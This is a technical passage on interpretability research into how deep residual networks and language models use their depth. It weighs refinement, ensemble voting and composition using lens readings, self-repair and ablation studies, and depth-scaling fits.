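$$\frac{f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}(h_{\ell-1})}{\lVert f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\rVert\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}(h_{\ell-1})\rVert}$$

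A cosine of −1 means the update points in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and 0 means it is perpendicular to the gradient. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that the average cosine was negative at every layer and usually more negative in the later ones, especially in the two deeper networks. They regard this and the small size of the later updates as the sign of refinement.

They also applied a classifier after each layer in the last group of each network. Accuracy rose very gradually with each layer. To find out which images accounted for the gains, they examined the last five layers of ResNet-110, focusing on the borderline images, which repeating the last layer had also helped to classify. Accuracy on the whole dataset barely changed over these layers, but when the network misclassified a borderline image at one layer, the next layer often corrected it. The network also became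 more confident, even about images it already classified correctly.

The changes are concentrated on borderline images largely because the updates are small, and a small update can't reverse a confident prediction. The gains in accuracy show that the changes tended to go in the right direction, but small fixed votes could also improve accuracy.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the gradient measurement on about 16 million tokens of text with Pythia 6.9B, the model from which they also deleted single layers. At every layer, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, so the updates were less than three degrees past perpendicular to the gradient.

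Even a cosine this small is unlikely to be due to chance. Belrose and colleagues treated the updates for a whole sequence of text as one vector with about 8.4 million entries, and random vectors with that many entries are almost exactly perpendicular to each other. When they compared 250 random vectors in pairs, only 5% of the cosines were below −0.0006, whereas almost all the cosines in Pythia were.

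The alignment is therefore real but weak. With a cosine of 0.05, only 0.25% of an update's squared length lies along the gradient, and to first order the rest has no effect on the loss. Some of the rest may be information that later layers need, as the compositional reading predicts. The measurement may also understate the alignment, because a few hard-to-predict tokens can dominate the gradient for a whole sequence, while the updates act on every token.

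Either way, the negative sign doesn't favour refinement, because fixed votes for the correct token also point against the gradient.

### Early guesses in language models

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, describe predictions that change far more between layers than the word "refinement" suggests. They applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, using Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time at the last layer. Later layers replaced almost 80% of these frequent-token predictions. When the first layer's top prediction was outside the thousand most frequent tokens, later layers replaced it almost every time.

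Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "Guess-then-Refine". In their explanation, the first layers have gathered little context and can't yet draw on facts stored in the middle of the network, so common tokens are the best available guess.

However, the tuned lens could show these guesses even if the model didn't make them. When a state contains almost no information about the next token, a lens best matches the final output by giving every token its average probability, which puts frequent tokens at the top. Gupta and colleagues ran further tests on the lens and report that their results do reflect the information in the early layers. This supports their claim that the information is scarce, but it doesn't show that the model has formed a guess that it will go on to improve.

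The early predictions also don't explain why lesions do so little harm, because a top prediction that the model later replaces four times out of five is hardly a usable estimate. If refinement explains the tolerance, it must happen in the middle and later layers.

On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the four answer letters rose to the top ranks within the first half of the model. In the second half, Pythia-6.9B kept switching its top prediction between them, with some preference for A in the middle layers. When labelling the sentiment of a text, it favoured "positive", on average, until the last layer.

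Gupta and colleagues confirmed the two phases without a lens by using activation patching, which copies a state from one run of a model into another. They took the state at the answer position of a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this early in the network, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it late. The change happened at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options above every other token.

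This looks like composition on a coarse scale: one set of layers finds the possible answers, and the next set selects among them. Within each phase, the layers could be voting or refining. The repeated switching between letters looks more like a close vote, in which each layer can change the leading answer, than a steady approach to one answer.

How soon a prediction settles depends on its difficulty. Gupta and colleagues found that function words and punctuation tended to become the top prediction in earlier layers than nouns and verbs did. In multi-token factual answers, such as "New York City", the first token took the most layers. Belrose and colleagues measured how many layers Pythia 12B needed before its top answer to a question stopped changing. Questions that took more layers tended to be those the model had learned later in training, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.66 on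 eleven tests.

Both readings can explain why easy predictions settle early. In a refining network, an easy case starts close to its target or needs only a few corrections. In a voting network, the early votes agree and build a lead that later votes can't overturn.

### Correct answers that later layers drop

A network's top prediction is sometimes correct at a middle layer and wrong at the last. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt studied such cases in *Overthinking the Truth* (2023). They gave language models several worked examples with wrong answers before asking a question, and decoded the intermediate states with the logit lens. According to Belrose and colleagues' summary, the wrong answers often affected predictions from earlier layers less than they affected the final predictions.

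Belrose and colleagues found the same effect with the tuned lens in BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, for which the logit lens is unreliable. When the prompt contained wrong examples, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer.

This result fits both explanations, although it seems to be the opposite of refinement. A language model learns to continue text, and after several wrong answers another wrong answer is a plausible continuation, so the later layers could be improving the model's prediction of the text while making its answer less accurate. In a voting network, later layers that respond to the examples would outvote earlier layers that favour the correct answer.

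Chess allows a clearer test, because researchers can check a move against both the winning line and the network's training target. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. This 15-layer transformer treats each square as a token. Unlike most current language models, it normalises the residual stream itself after every addition. Sandmann and colleagues adapted the logit lens by removing the later layers' updates but keeping their normalisations. They did not train a correction, and they point out that lenses trained to match the final output penalise the disagreements they wanted to study.

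They then held a tournament between players that took their moves from different depths of the network. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91%.

| Moves decoded after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input only | 351 |
| Layer 1 | 609 |
| Layer 6 | 993 |
| Layer 11 | 1,082 |
| Layer 14 | 1,670 |
| Layer 15 (full network) | 2,268 |

Playing strength rose at every layer, but the network's ranking of the legal moves did not converge steadily. Sandmann and colleagues compared each layer's ranking with the final one using Kendall's tau. The correlation stayed near zero through the middle layers and rose sharply only near the end. The spread of probability over the moves hardly changed, so the layers were reordering the moves and not just concentrating probability on the same ones. In one puzzle, the top-ranked move changed from a queen move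 to a capture, then to a check, then to a quiet rook move, and finally, in the full network, to the winning knight sacrifice.

Equal and independent votes would not produce this pattern. If every layer added a normally distributed vote of the same typical size to each move's score, Kendall's tau would already be about 0.5 halfway through the network. Steady refinement of a single ranking doesn't fit the pattern well either. The last layers may add much larger votes, or they may depend on something that earlier layers compute without yet favouring the right move. Leela's unusual normalisation may also change how much weight the early updates keep, so the result may not apply to standard language models.

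The full network solved 88.6% of a set of 10,000 puzzles. Earlier layers had solved many of the puzzles it failed. Some of these earlier solutions could be luck, since each layer is another chance to hit on the right move. To check, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles and looked for signs that the network had calculated the winning line. A simple classifier could identify the third move of the line from the internal states with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that the network solved. Interfering with the states that represented this move also lowered the score of the correct first move. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain most of these cases.

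About 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. In 63% of the puzzles, the correct solution was still predicted after the last layer's attention step and was lost only in that layer's feed-forward network.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a general preference for safe play. To test the idea, they added a vector to the state just before the last layer that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten solutions. On the general set of puzzles, the network solved 519 more but failed 129 it had solved before. The experiment supports their explanation but doesn't show how the last layer works, because the added vector also reaches the readout directly through the residual stream. The chosen move could therefore change even if the last layer's update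 stayed the same.

The ensemble reading can explain why the network finds a correct answer and then drops it. If the last layer added a preference for safety in every position, that preference would be close to a fixed vote, which usually helps but occasionally overrides a correct calculation. This would be true voting only if the preference were largely independent of what the earlier layers had found, which Sandmann and colleagues did not test.

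Greff's condition for refinement concerns averages over many inputs, so it allows a layer to make some estimates worse. A stricter version of the refinement reading requires every layer to improve the estimate for every input. One could defend the stricter version, as with the wrong examples, by arguing that the layers were approaching a target other than the correct answer.

That defence fails for the chess network Leela. Leela is trained to match the results of a search through possible continuations, so Sandmann and colleagues ran this search on the forgotten puzzles. The search gave an average of 93.1% of its weight to the correct move. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the prediction before the last layer was closer to the search result than the final prediction was. The last layer therefore made most of these predictions worse by the network's training measure, even though it adds about 600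 Elo points to the network's overall strength.

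## How the remaining layers respond to a deletion

To learn what a layer would do if the earlier layers had done something else, researchers remove one part of a network and record what each later part then adds to the residual stream. They can't learn this from predictions read from an intact network.

How the remaining layers respond to a deletion is more informative than the damage, which can be small because later layers compensated. If layers cast fixed votes, their outputs would not change. If they refine a shared estimate, their outputs would change in a way that offsets the damage. Under composition, where each layer builds on the results of earlier ones, the changes have no reason to offset the damage and might well add to it. A useful measurement therefore has to record the direction of the changes as well as their size.

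### Direct, total and compensatory effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe the response with three quantities, all measured on the score of a single token. A component's direct effect is what its update adds to that score without passing through later layers. The total effect of removing the component is the change in the score once all the consequences have spread through the network. The compensatory effect is the sum of the changes in the later components' direct effects. If the scale of the final normalisation stays fixed,

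$$\text{change in score} = -\,\text{direct effect} + \text{compensatory effect}$$

Suppose four components, in the order A to D, together give the correct token a score of 5, and a researcher removes A.

| Component | Adds when intact | Adds after A is removed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | – |
| B | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| C | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| D | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Score | 5.0 | 4.2 |

Deleting A removes its direct effect of 2.0, but the score falls by only 0.8. The difference of 1.2 is the compensatory effect, of which 0.7 comes from B adding more and 0.5 from C subtracting less. D's contribution doesn't change, so it behaves like a fixed vote. Researchers call this partial recovery self-repair.

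The compensatory effect is always zero in the ten-layer voting network, but in the refining network it makes up for nearly all of a missing first layer. The measure covers only what each component adds directly to one token's score. A later layer could also restore a missing feature that other layers need, which would show up only in what those other layers write.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a 32-layer language model with seven billion parameters and the same design as DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. At the last position of each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention step with that step's output on a different prompt. This method, resample ablation, removes information about the current prompt while keeping the values realistic. They used 15 replacement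 prompts each time because results from single replacements varied a lot.

McGrath and colleagues expected the total damage from removing a component to be at least as large as the direct effect, since the removal might also disrupt later components. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. In one example, they replaced the attention output in layer 18. The attention step in layer 20 then added more to the top token's score than before, while the other attention steps hardly changed. Many of the later feed-forward networks had been lowering that score, and they now lowered it less. The researchers called the increased contribution from another attention step the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

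Backups can develop without dropout, which earlier work on GPT-2 had suggested as a cause. This model developed them even though DeepMind trained it without dropout or any other random omission of layers.

Across all prompts, the relation between direct and compensatory effects was strongest at layer 23, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures how well the direct effect predicted the compensation, not how much of the damage the later layers repaired. Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score. The relation between the two effects was weak for early layers, which have almost no direct effect and influence the output through later layers. The last layers have few layers after them to compensate.

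The type of compensation also changed with depth. After removals in early layers, most of it came from later attention steps. After removals at layer 23, almost all of it came from feed-forward networks that subtracted less than usual. The most predictable compensation in the study therefore happened mostly because later networks erased less, not because another component took over.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to explain why erasure and backup can look alike. The output is $x + f$, where $f$ is the contribution of a later component that depends on $x$. If $f = -x$, the later component always erases $x$, and the output is zero whether or not $x is present. If $f$ is zero when $x$ is present but supplies the usual value of $x$ when $x$ is missing, the later component is a true backup. Removing $x$ leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but in the first case $x$ never affected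 the output.

These results rule out fixed votes for the components that changed. They are weaker evidence against fixed votes in the rest of the network, since the direct effects of most attention steps barely changed, and McGrath and colleagues describe the layers as relatively loosely coupled.

### Rescaling and erasure after removing single heads

An attention step consists of several heads that work in parallel, each adding its own output. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced single heads instead of whole attention steps and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the removed head's direct effect. If a head contributed 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2 without it, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

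They found self-repair in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, even for heads in the last layer of Pythia. Those heads have no attention or feed-forward step after them, because Pythia runs the two in parallel. The explanation is the final normalisation, which divides the state by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the state shorter, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number $S'$ and amplifies everything that remains:

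$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.3 and the second subtracts 0.51. The score falls by only 0.21 because the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

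Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They examined only the tokens where the head mattered most, and clipped values to between 0% and 100%. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

Rescaling also helps the prediction less than these scores suggest, because it multiplies the wrong tokens' scores too. If the correct token has a score of 15 and leads its closest rival by 3, a 2% increase in scale adds 0.3 to its score but only 0.06 to its lead. Studies that measure the lead of one answer over another should therefore find a smaller contribution from normalisation.

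Rushing and Nanda also found erasure at the level of single neurons in the feed-forward networks. If a head adds $x$ to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, removing the head lowers the score by only $0.3x$. A few neurons can do much of the repair. In Llama-7B, each feed-forward network has 11,008 neurons, but the one that contributed most to the repair offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The neurons involved varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

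The amount of repair varied just as much. For the same head, it could be negligible on one token and more than offset the deletion on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction. Some heads had a substantial direct effect that hardly predicted how much the score would change when they were removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

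Rushing and Nanda tentatively connect self-repair to the refinement reading, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. In one test, they added three times a head's output to that head's own input. One head in GPT-2 Medium then contributed less, as if part of its work had already been done, but other heads contributed more, and some showed a mixture of the two. Rushing and Nanda also report, from informal observation, that certain basic heads don't seem to be repaired, including heads that attend to the previous token and heads that continue a repeated pattern.

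### Backup heads that copy a name

The best-studied backups appear in the indirect object identification task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should predict "Mary", not "John". In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads known as name movers help write the correct name.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three name movers changes the correct name's lead by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. If each head's vote were fixed, the joint damage would equal that sum, apart from the effects of normalisation.

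Gong and colleagues then looked for backups by measuring how much more damage each head's removal does once the name movers are gone. Ranking heads by this increase identified the known backups with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Ranking them by the damage their removal does in the intact model scored only 0.60, so a backup can look almost irrelevant until the head it replaces is missing. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40. How much the backups matter therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the network is damaged.

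They also removed the name movers but kept the usual outputs of the heads their method had selected. The correct name's lead then dropped sharply, so the repair must have come from changes in the selected heads' outputs. If each head cast a fixed vote, its output would not change when other heads were removed.

Rushing and Nanda observed the backup heads copying names in ordinary text, so the backups don't seem to exist only to replace deleted heads. When they gave the backups the state that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to copy names. This suggests that heads in different layers can do the same job, and that the later heads respond to information that the job still needs doing. The network has parallel routes to the answer, consistent with the ensemble reading, but whether it uses one route depends on what another has already done.

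### Counterweights already present in the intact network

*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, published in October 2026 by Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, questions whether self-repair is a response to damage. They argue that later components already oppose a component in the intact network, and that removing it only releases this opposition. An ordinary ablation compares only two conditions, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on after damage from one that always responds in proportion to its input.

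They therefore varied the strength of a signal instead of deleting it. The models' task was to judge whether a statement was true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with seven to nine billion parameters, they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that together accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the answer.

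For a given pair of statements, let $m$ be the average activity of a core neuron and $\Delta$ its activity on the partner statement minus its activity on the current one. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ then gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its normal value. At 0, its value doesn't distinguish the two statements, and at −1, it takes the value it normally has for the partner statement.

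This scale may explain some of the noise in other studies, because setting a neuron to zero applies a different dose to every pair. Suppose the neuron's activity is 5 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner. Setting it to zero while the model processes the true statement gives a dose of −1.5. With values of 5 and 4, the same deletion gives a dose of −9, far beyond anything that occurs naturally.

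Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 later units supported the correct answer at different doses. The units were neurons and similar fixed directions within the network. They chose them for the words they promote or suppress, such as "true", "false" and "lie". If a unit switched on only after damage, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. They found roughly a straight line instead:

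$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

$E_r$ is the contribution of unit $r$ to the correct answer's lead. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly the unit depends on the core. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, which opposes the core's signal, and a unit with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on. Of the 81 units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

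The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and tested it at ½ and −½. The median prediction error was at most 9% of the unit's response range, and the lines explained 65–91% of the variance, depending on the model. The alignment between the core's output weights and a unit's input weights also predicted how the units ranked by slope (rank correlation 0.73). Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the changes they checked. In GPT-2 Small's name-copying task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

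The evidence against a sudden switch is weaker than the straight lines make it look. The tests averaged over hundreds of statement pairs, so if a unit switched on at a different dose for each pair, its average contribution would still rise gradually. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the results at intermediate doses show a smooth response but don't rule out other smooth curves. They also studied mainly one task and chose units based on the units' vocabulary, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold elsewhere.

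The straight-line rule also allows backups that are inactive in the intact network. If $\text{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.5, the unit contributes nothing at the normal dose and 0.5 when the core's signal is gone. Gong's method would identify this unit as a dormant backup, while Ahmad and colleagues would call it a counterweight with a constant slope. The unit's response rule is fixed, but its output changes with its input.

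A refining layer follows the same kind of rule. In the four-layer example, each layer closes half of the distance to 10, so its update is

$$\frac{10 - h}{2} = 5 - \frac{h}{2}$$

The update is a constant plus a term that opposes the current state, so no layer has to detect that another is missing. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish the passive release of an existing connection from a reactive process, but refinement requires only that the update depend on the current state in this way. A non-zero slope is evidence against fixed votes, whether or not researchers call it self-repair.

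But their counterweights don't behave like complete refining layers. One neuron in Gemma, associated with the word "wrong", lowers the correct answer's lead by about 2.1 in the intact model, summed over true and false statements. When the core's signal is reversed, the neuron raises the lead by about 1.1. A straight line between these values puts its contribution at about −0.5 when the core gives no signal, so it would still lower the lead, whereas a refining layer should raise it. The neuron seems to limit the strength of the signal without finding the answer itself.

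### Less self-repair in larger models

A counterweight could still be part of refinement if earlier layers tend to overshoot. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, examined this possibility using the same name-copying task. Alongside heads that retrieve the correct name, they identified heads that suppress it. When they removed retrieval heads, they split the repair exactly into three parts:

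$$D - H = R + B + N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution lost by removing the heads, and $H$ is the fall in the correct name's lead that remains at the output. $R$ is the reduction in suppression, $B$ is the net change in all other components, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation.

In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads produced a total repair of 0.97. Reduced suppression accounted for 0.32 and the other components for 0.51, which leaves 0.14 for normalisation. Normalisation's share is much smaller than one might expect from Rushing and Nanda's 30%, perhaps partly because the repair here is measured on one name's lead over another, not on a single token's score. Later components also compensated for partial damage. Storing ten retrieval heads of Pythia-410M at deliberately low precision reduced their direct contribution by 1.70, but the correct name's lead fell by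 only 0.54.

They then compared six Pythia models of different sizes at the same direct loss of 0.5. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, repaired about 0.55, slightly more than the loss. The largest, with 12 billion, repaired only about 0.12. The largest model repaired less partly because it had less suppression to release. In the intact models, suppression heads lowered the correct name's lead by about 1.1 in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest.

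Logit lens readings suggested a reason. In the four smaller models, the correct name's lead rose above its final value in the middle of the network and then fell, whereas in the two largest it was highest at the output. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models depend more on late suppression to correct an overshoot. Suppression and overshoot also followed broadly the same course during training. As they acknowledge, this correlation doesn't establish that suppression developed to correct the overshoot. Logit lens readings can also be biased.

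If they are right, late suppression is a form of refinement, because it brings an exaggerated lead back to a suitable size. It would be more like refinement in large steps than a gradual approach to the answer. The results also make self-repair less likely as a general explanation for why networks tolerate missing layers. The larger models repaired much less of this damage, but in Lad and colleagues' deletion experiments, models with more layers were more robust. The comparison is indirect, since one study removed heads used in a single task and the other removed whole layers.

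### Weak dependence in the second half of a model

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied whole layers in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 of them. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the update of each later layer changed:

$$\frac{\lVert u_\ell - \bar{u}_\ell \rVert}{\lVert u_\ell \rVert}$$

$u_\ell$ is the normal update of layer $\ell$, and $\bar{u}_\ell$ is its update after the skip. The experiment used ten maths problems from GSM8K and recorded the largest change at any token, because some layers might depend on each other only occasionally.

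Skipping a layer in the first half changed later updates considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less but affected the model's predictions about as much. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the later layers perform "important, but independent, computations" that refine the predicted probabilities.

Independent contributions to the output count as votes in this report, so the paper's result is some of the best evidence for voting in a large language model, even though the paper describes it as refinement. It uses "refine" to mean that the later layers make small adjustments to the prediction, which need not depend on one another.

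The result doesn't rule out refinement in the stricter sense, because small changes in many layers can add up to a large total response. Suppose each of the 40 layers in the second half closed 5% of the remaining gap to a target. Skipping the first of them would increase each later update by only about 5%, but the 39 remaining layers would together make up for 86% of the missing update. The measure also doesn't capture the direction of each change, so it can't show whether the later updates offset the damage or add to it.

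Csordás and colleagues also skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect at later ones. Layers in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few near the output. They therefore don't seem to produce intermediate results that the model reuses later in the text. The researchers also found that the model made no more use of late layers on harder maths problems or on questions with more steps, though they had expected it to. This counts against composition in the second half, at least on the problems they tried.

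The updates also changed direction near the middle of the network. For most of the first half, they tended to point against the existing state, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing features. In the second half, they tended to point in the same direction as the state, strengthening what was already there. This only mildly supports voting. Votes for the same answer would reinforce each other in this way, but small refinements could too, as long as the state had not yet reached its target.

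The researchers also trained linear maps to predict the states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a smaller one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. They infer that the deeper model spreads similar computations over more layers, each making a smaller change. If so, each layer may depend less on any single predecessor, whether the network works by voting or by refinement.

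### Which reading each form of repair supports

Researchers have used self-repair as evidence for both explanations. Lad and colleagues cite it in the same paper as a sign of parallel paths and, in the introduction, as support for iterative inference. *Is One Layer Enough?* also cites it in favour of iterative inference, on the grounds that later layers correct or mitigate the errors of earlier ones. Much of the disagreement comes from using the term "self-repair" for several mechanisms.

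| Form of repair | What changes after the deletion | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | The final normalisation amplifies the remaining updates | Neither reading, since fixed votes allow it too |
| Backup components | A later component writes more of what is missing | Parallel routes, but not independent votes |
| Reduced erasure | A later component subtracts less | Refinement, if the subtraction improves the intact prediction |
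| Error-dependent correction | Later updates change in whatever direction reduces the error | Refinement |

Backup components are the hardest to classify. A backup head that copies the name from the original sentence produces the answer by another route, as a member of an ensemble would, rather than improving an existing estimate. But it contributes less when the name movers are working, so adding more such heads would not add independent votes. This arrangement can be more robust to single lesions than voting, because the backup contributes most when the other heads are missing.

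Reduced erasure is better evidence for refinement when the intact network overshoots, as the smaller Pythia models seem to. If the network doesn't overshoot, a later component that always subtracts 70% of an earlier one's contribution would make the normal prediction worse, but deleting the earlier component would still produce the same apparent repair.

Direct evidence for error-dependent correction is scarce. Most of these experiments remove a component that supports the correct answer, so anything that opposes that component will appear to correct the error. Ahmad and colleagues' reversed doses are a stricter test because they make the core support the wrong answer. The featured counterweights still opposed the core, which helped the correct answer, but they also opposed it in the intact model, when it was right. They responded to the strength of the core's signal, not to whether it was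 correct, so they improve a prediction only when the core is wrong or its signal is too strong.

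## Controlled training runs and the effect of depth on loss

Researchers can train networks of different depths and compare their losses, instead of removing layers from a trained network. The comparison gives a depth exponent. The part of the loss that depends on depth is inversely proportional to the number of layers raised to this exponent. Doubling the number of layers therefore halves that part of the loss if the exponent is 1, and cuts it to an eighth if the exponent is 3.

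Voting with independent errors predicts an exponent of 1, while refinement along a smooth path predicts a larger one. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues tested both predictions in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. They found an exponent close to 1 in language models and concluded that most layers average out each other's errors. This supports voting more quantitatively than deletion experiments can, but some kinds of refinement also give an exponent of 1.

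### Deriving the exponents

Liu and colleagues compare three ways a network could use extra layers. The first is the compositional reading, which they call compositional assembly. The second, ensemble averaging, is voting in which every layer attempts the whole transformation. In the third, procedural assembly, each layer takes a short step along a smooth path from the starting state to the final one.

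An ordinary differential equation (ODE) describes a smooth path by giving the direction of travel at every point. A network with $L$ layers approximates the path with $L$ straight steps. Let $e_\ell$ be the difference between the network's state after layer $\ell$ and the correct state at that point. Then

$$e_{\ell+1} = e_\ell + \frac{1}{L}\big(f_\ell - f^\circ_\ell\big) + \int_{\ell/L}^{(\ell+1)/L}\big(f^\circ_\ell - f^*(s)\big)\,ds$$

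Here $f_\ell$ is the direction the next layer has learned, $f^\circ_\ell$ is the best direction it could learn, and $f^*$ is the true direction, which changes during the step. The second term on the right is training error. The third is discretisation error, which arises because the layer takes a straight step along a curved path.

Once training has converged, discretisation error dominates. The true direction changes by about $1/L$ during a step of length $1/L$, so each layer adds an error of order $1/L^2$. In the worst case, all $L$ errors point the same way and add up to order $1/L$. If they are independent, they partly cancel and their sum is of order $\sqrt{L}/L^2 = L^{-3/2}$. The loss near its minimum is roughly quadratic in the error of the state, so the loss falls as $1/L^2$ in the worst case and as $1/L^3$ in the independent case.

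In ensemble averaging, each layer supplies $1/L$ of the total change, so its error is of order $1/L$. Independent errors of this size have a sum of order $1/\sqrt{L}$, and the loss falls as $1/L$. If the errors all pointed the same way, extra layers would not help.

Liu and colleagues treat independent errors as the typical case, but this isn't obvious on a smooth path, where neighbouring steps err in the same direction because they cut the same bend. Suppose the correct path shrinks the gap to a target continuously until 36.8% of it remains. Ten layers that each close a tenth of the remaining gap leave 34.9%, and twenty layers that each close a twentieth leave 35.8%. Doubling the depth halves the error and so reduces the loss to about a quarter, which is the worst-case exponent of 2. But training could improve on this by adjusting the steps, since ten layers that each close about 9.5% of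 the remaining gap would finish in the right place. Training may therefore remove the systematic part of the error and leave a remainder that behaves more like independent noise.

### Learning from a 128-layer teacher

Liu and colleagues trained small residual "student" networks to imitate a deeper "teacher" network, in order to produce each regime on purpose. The states had 32 dimensions, and each layer was a feed-forward network without attention. The teacher had 128 layers with random weights, and the students had between 6 and 48 layers. Each student had to match the teacher's probabilities over 128 possible outputs for random input vectors. All the networks had the same width, so any remaining error had to come from too few layers or too little training.

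The teacher's weights determined how smooth its path was. In one version, all 128 layers shared weights, so neighbouring layers applied the same function to slightly different states and the path was nearly smooth. In the other, every layer had its own random weights, so the state took a random walk with a new direction at each layer. A student with fewer layers can't follow this walk step by step, so its layers have to approximate the total change.

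After 40,000 training steps, the students of the teacher with independent weights had a depth exponent of about 1, whether the target probabilities were spread out or concentrated on a few outputs. For the students of the teacher with shared weights, the exponent ranged from about 1 with highly concentrated targets to about 3 with spread-out ones. In longer runs with spread-out targets, it started near 1 and approached 3 as training went on.

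Liu and colleagues attribute the low values on the smooth path to incomplete training. When the targets are concentrated, many final states give almost the same output, which weakens the gradient and slows learning. These students' losses were still falling when training ended. While training error dominates, each layer's error is of order $1/L$, and independent errors of that size give an exponent of 1, as in averaging.

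In a further experiment, the researchers changed the students' layers so that each one took a half step, computed a direction from there, and applied that direction to the original state. This is the midpoint method from numerical analysis, which follows a smooth curve more closely than plain steps do.

| | Errors all point the same way | Errors are independent | Measured in trained students |
|---|---|---|---|
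| Averaging, either kind of layer | 0 | 1 | About 1 |
| Smooth path, plain steps | 2 | 3 | About 3 |
| Smooth path, midpoint steps | 4 | 5 | About 4 |

The midpoint layers raised the exponent only for the teacher with the smooth path. Liu and colleagues suggest that the exponent stayed below 5 because the larger students had not finished training. This experiment is the best evidence that the two kinds of teacher produce different mechanisms, since midpoint layers are a better way of following a curve and help only when the teacher's path is smooth.

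### Small rotations and an inverse-depth fit in language models

Language models have no known teacher, so Liu and colleagues looked for indirect signs of each regime. They measured how far each layer turned the state in the 24-layer model Pythia-410m, on about two million tokens of web text. The first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees. For 99.6% of tokens, the layers in between turned it by similar, smaller angles, close to an idealised pattern of 26 degrees per layer. For the remaining tokens, usually the first in a document, the state stopped changing early.

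In the Pythia models, each middle layer rotated the state by an angle roughly inversely proportional to the model's depth. Liu and colleagues conclude that composition does not describe most layers. If it did, they argue, simple inputs would stop changing early, and a deeper model would repeat a shallower model's early steps and then add new ones. But a deeper model could also spread the same levels of representation over more layers. Angles measure how much the state changes, not what a layer computes, so evenly sized rotations are only moderate evidence against composition.

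Neighbouring updates in Pythia-410m pointed in quite different directions, whereas steps along a smooth path should be nearly parallel. This evidence is less decisive because even the toy students that learned from the smooth path had updates far from parallel, though more closely aligned than those of the other students. Liu and colleagues suspect that limited training or symmetries in the network kept these updates from aligning further.

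They then fitted the loss of language models of many sizes, using results that other researchers had reconstructed from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments. The formula has separate terms for the width $m$, the depth $L$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{c_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}} + \text{constant}$$

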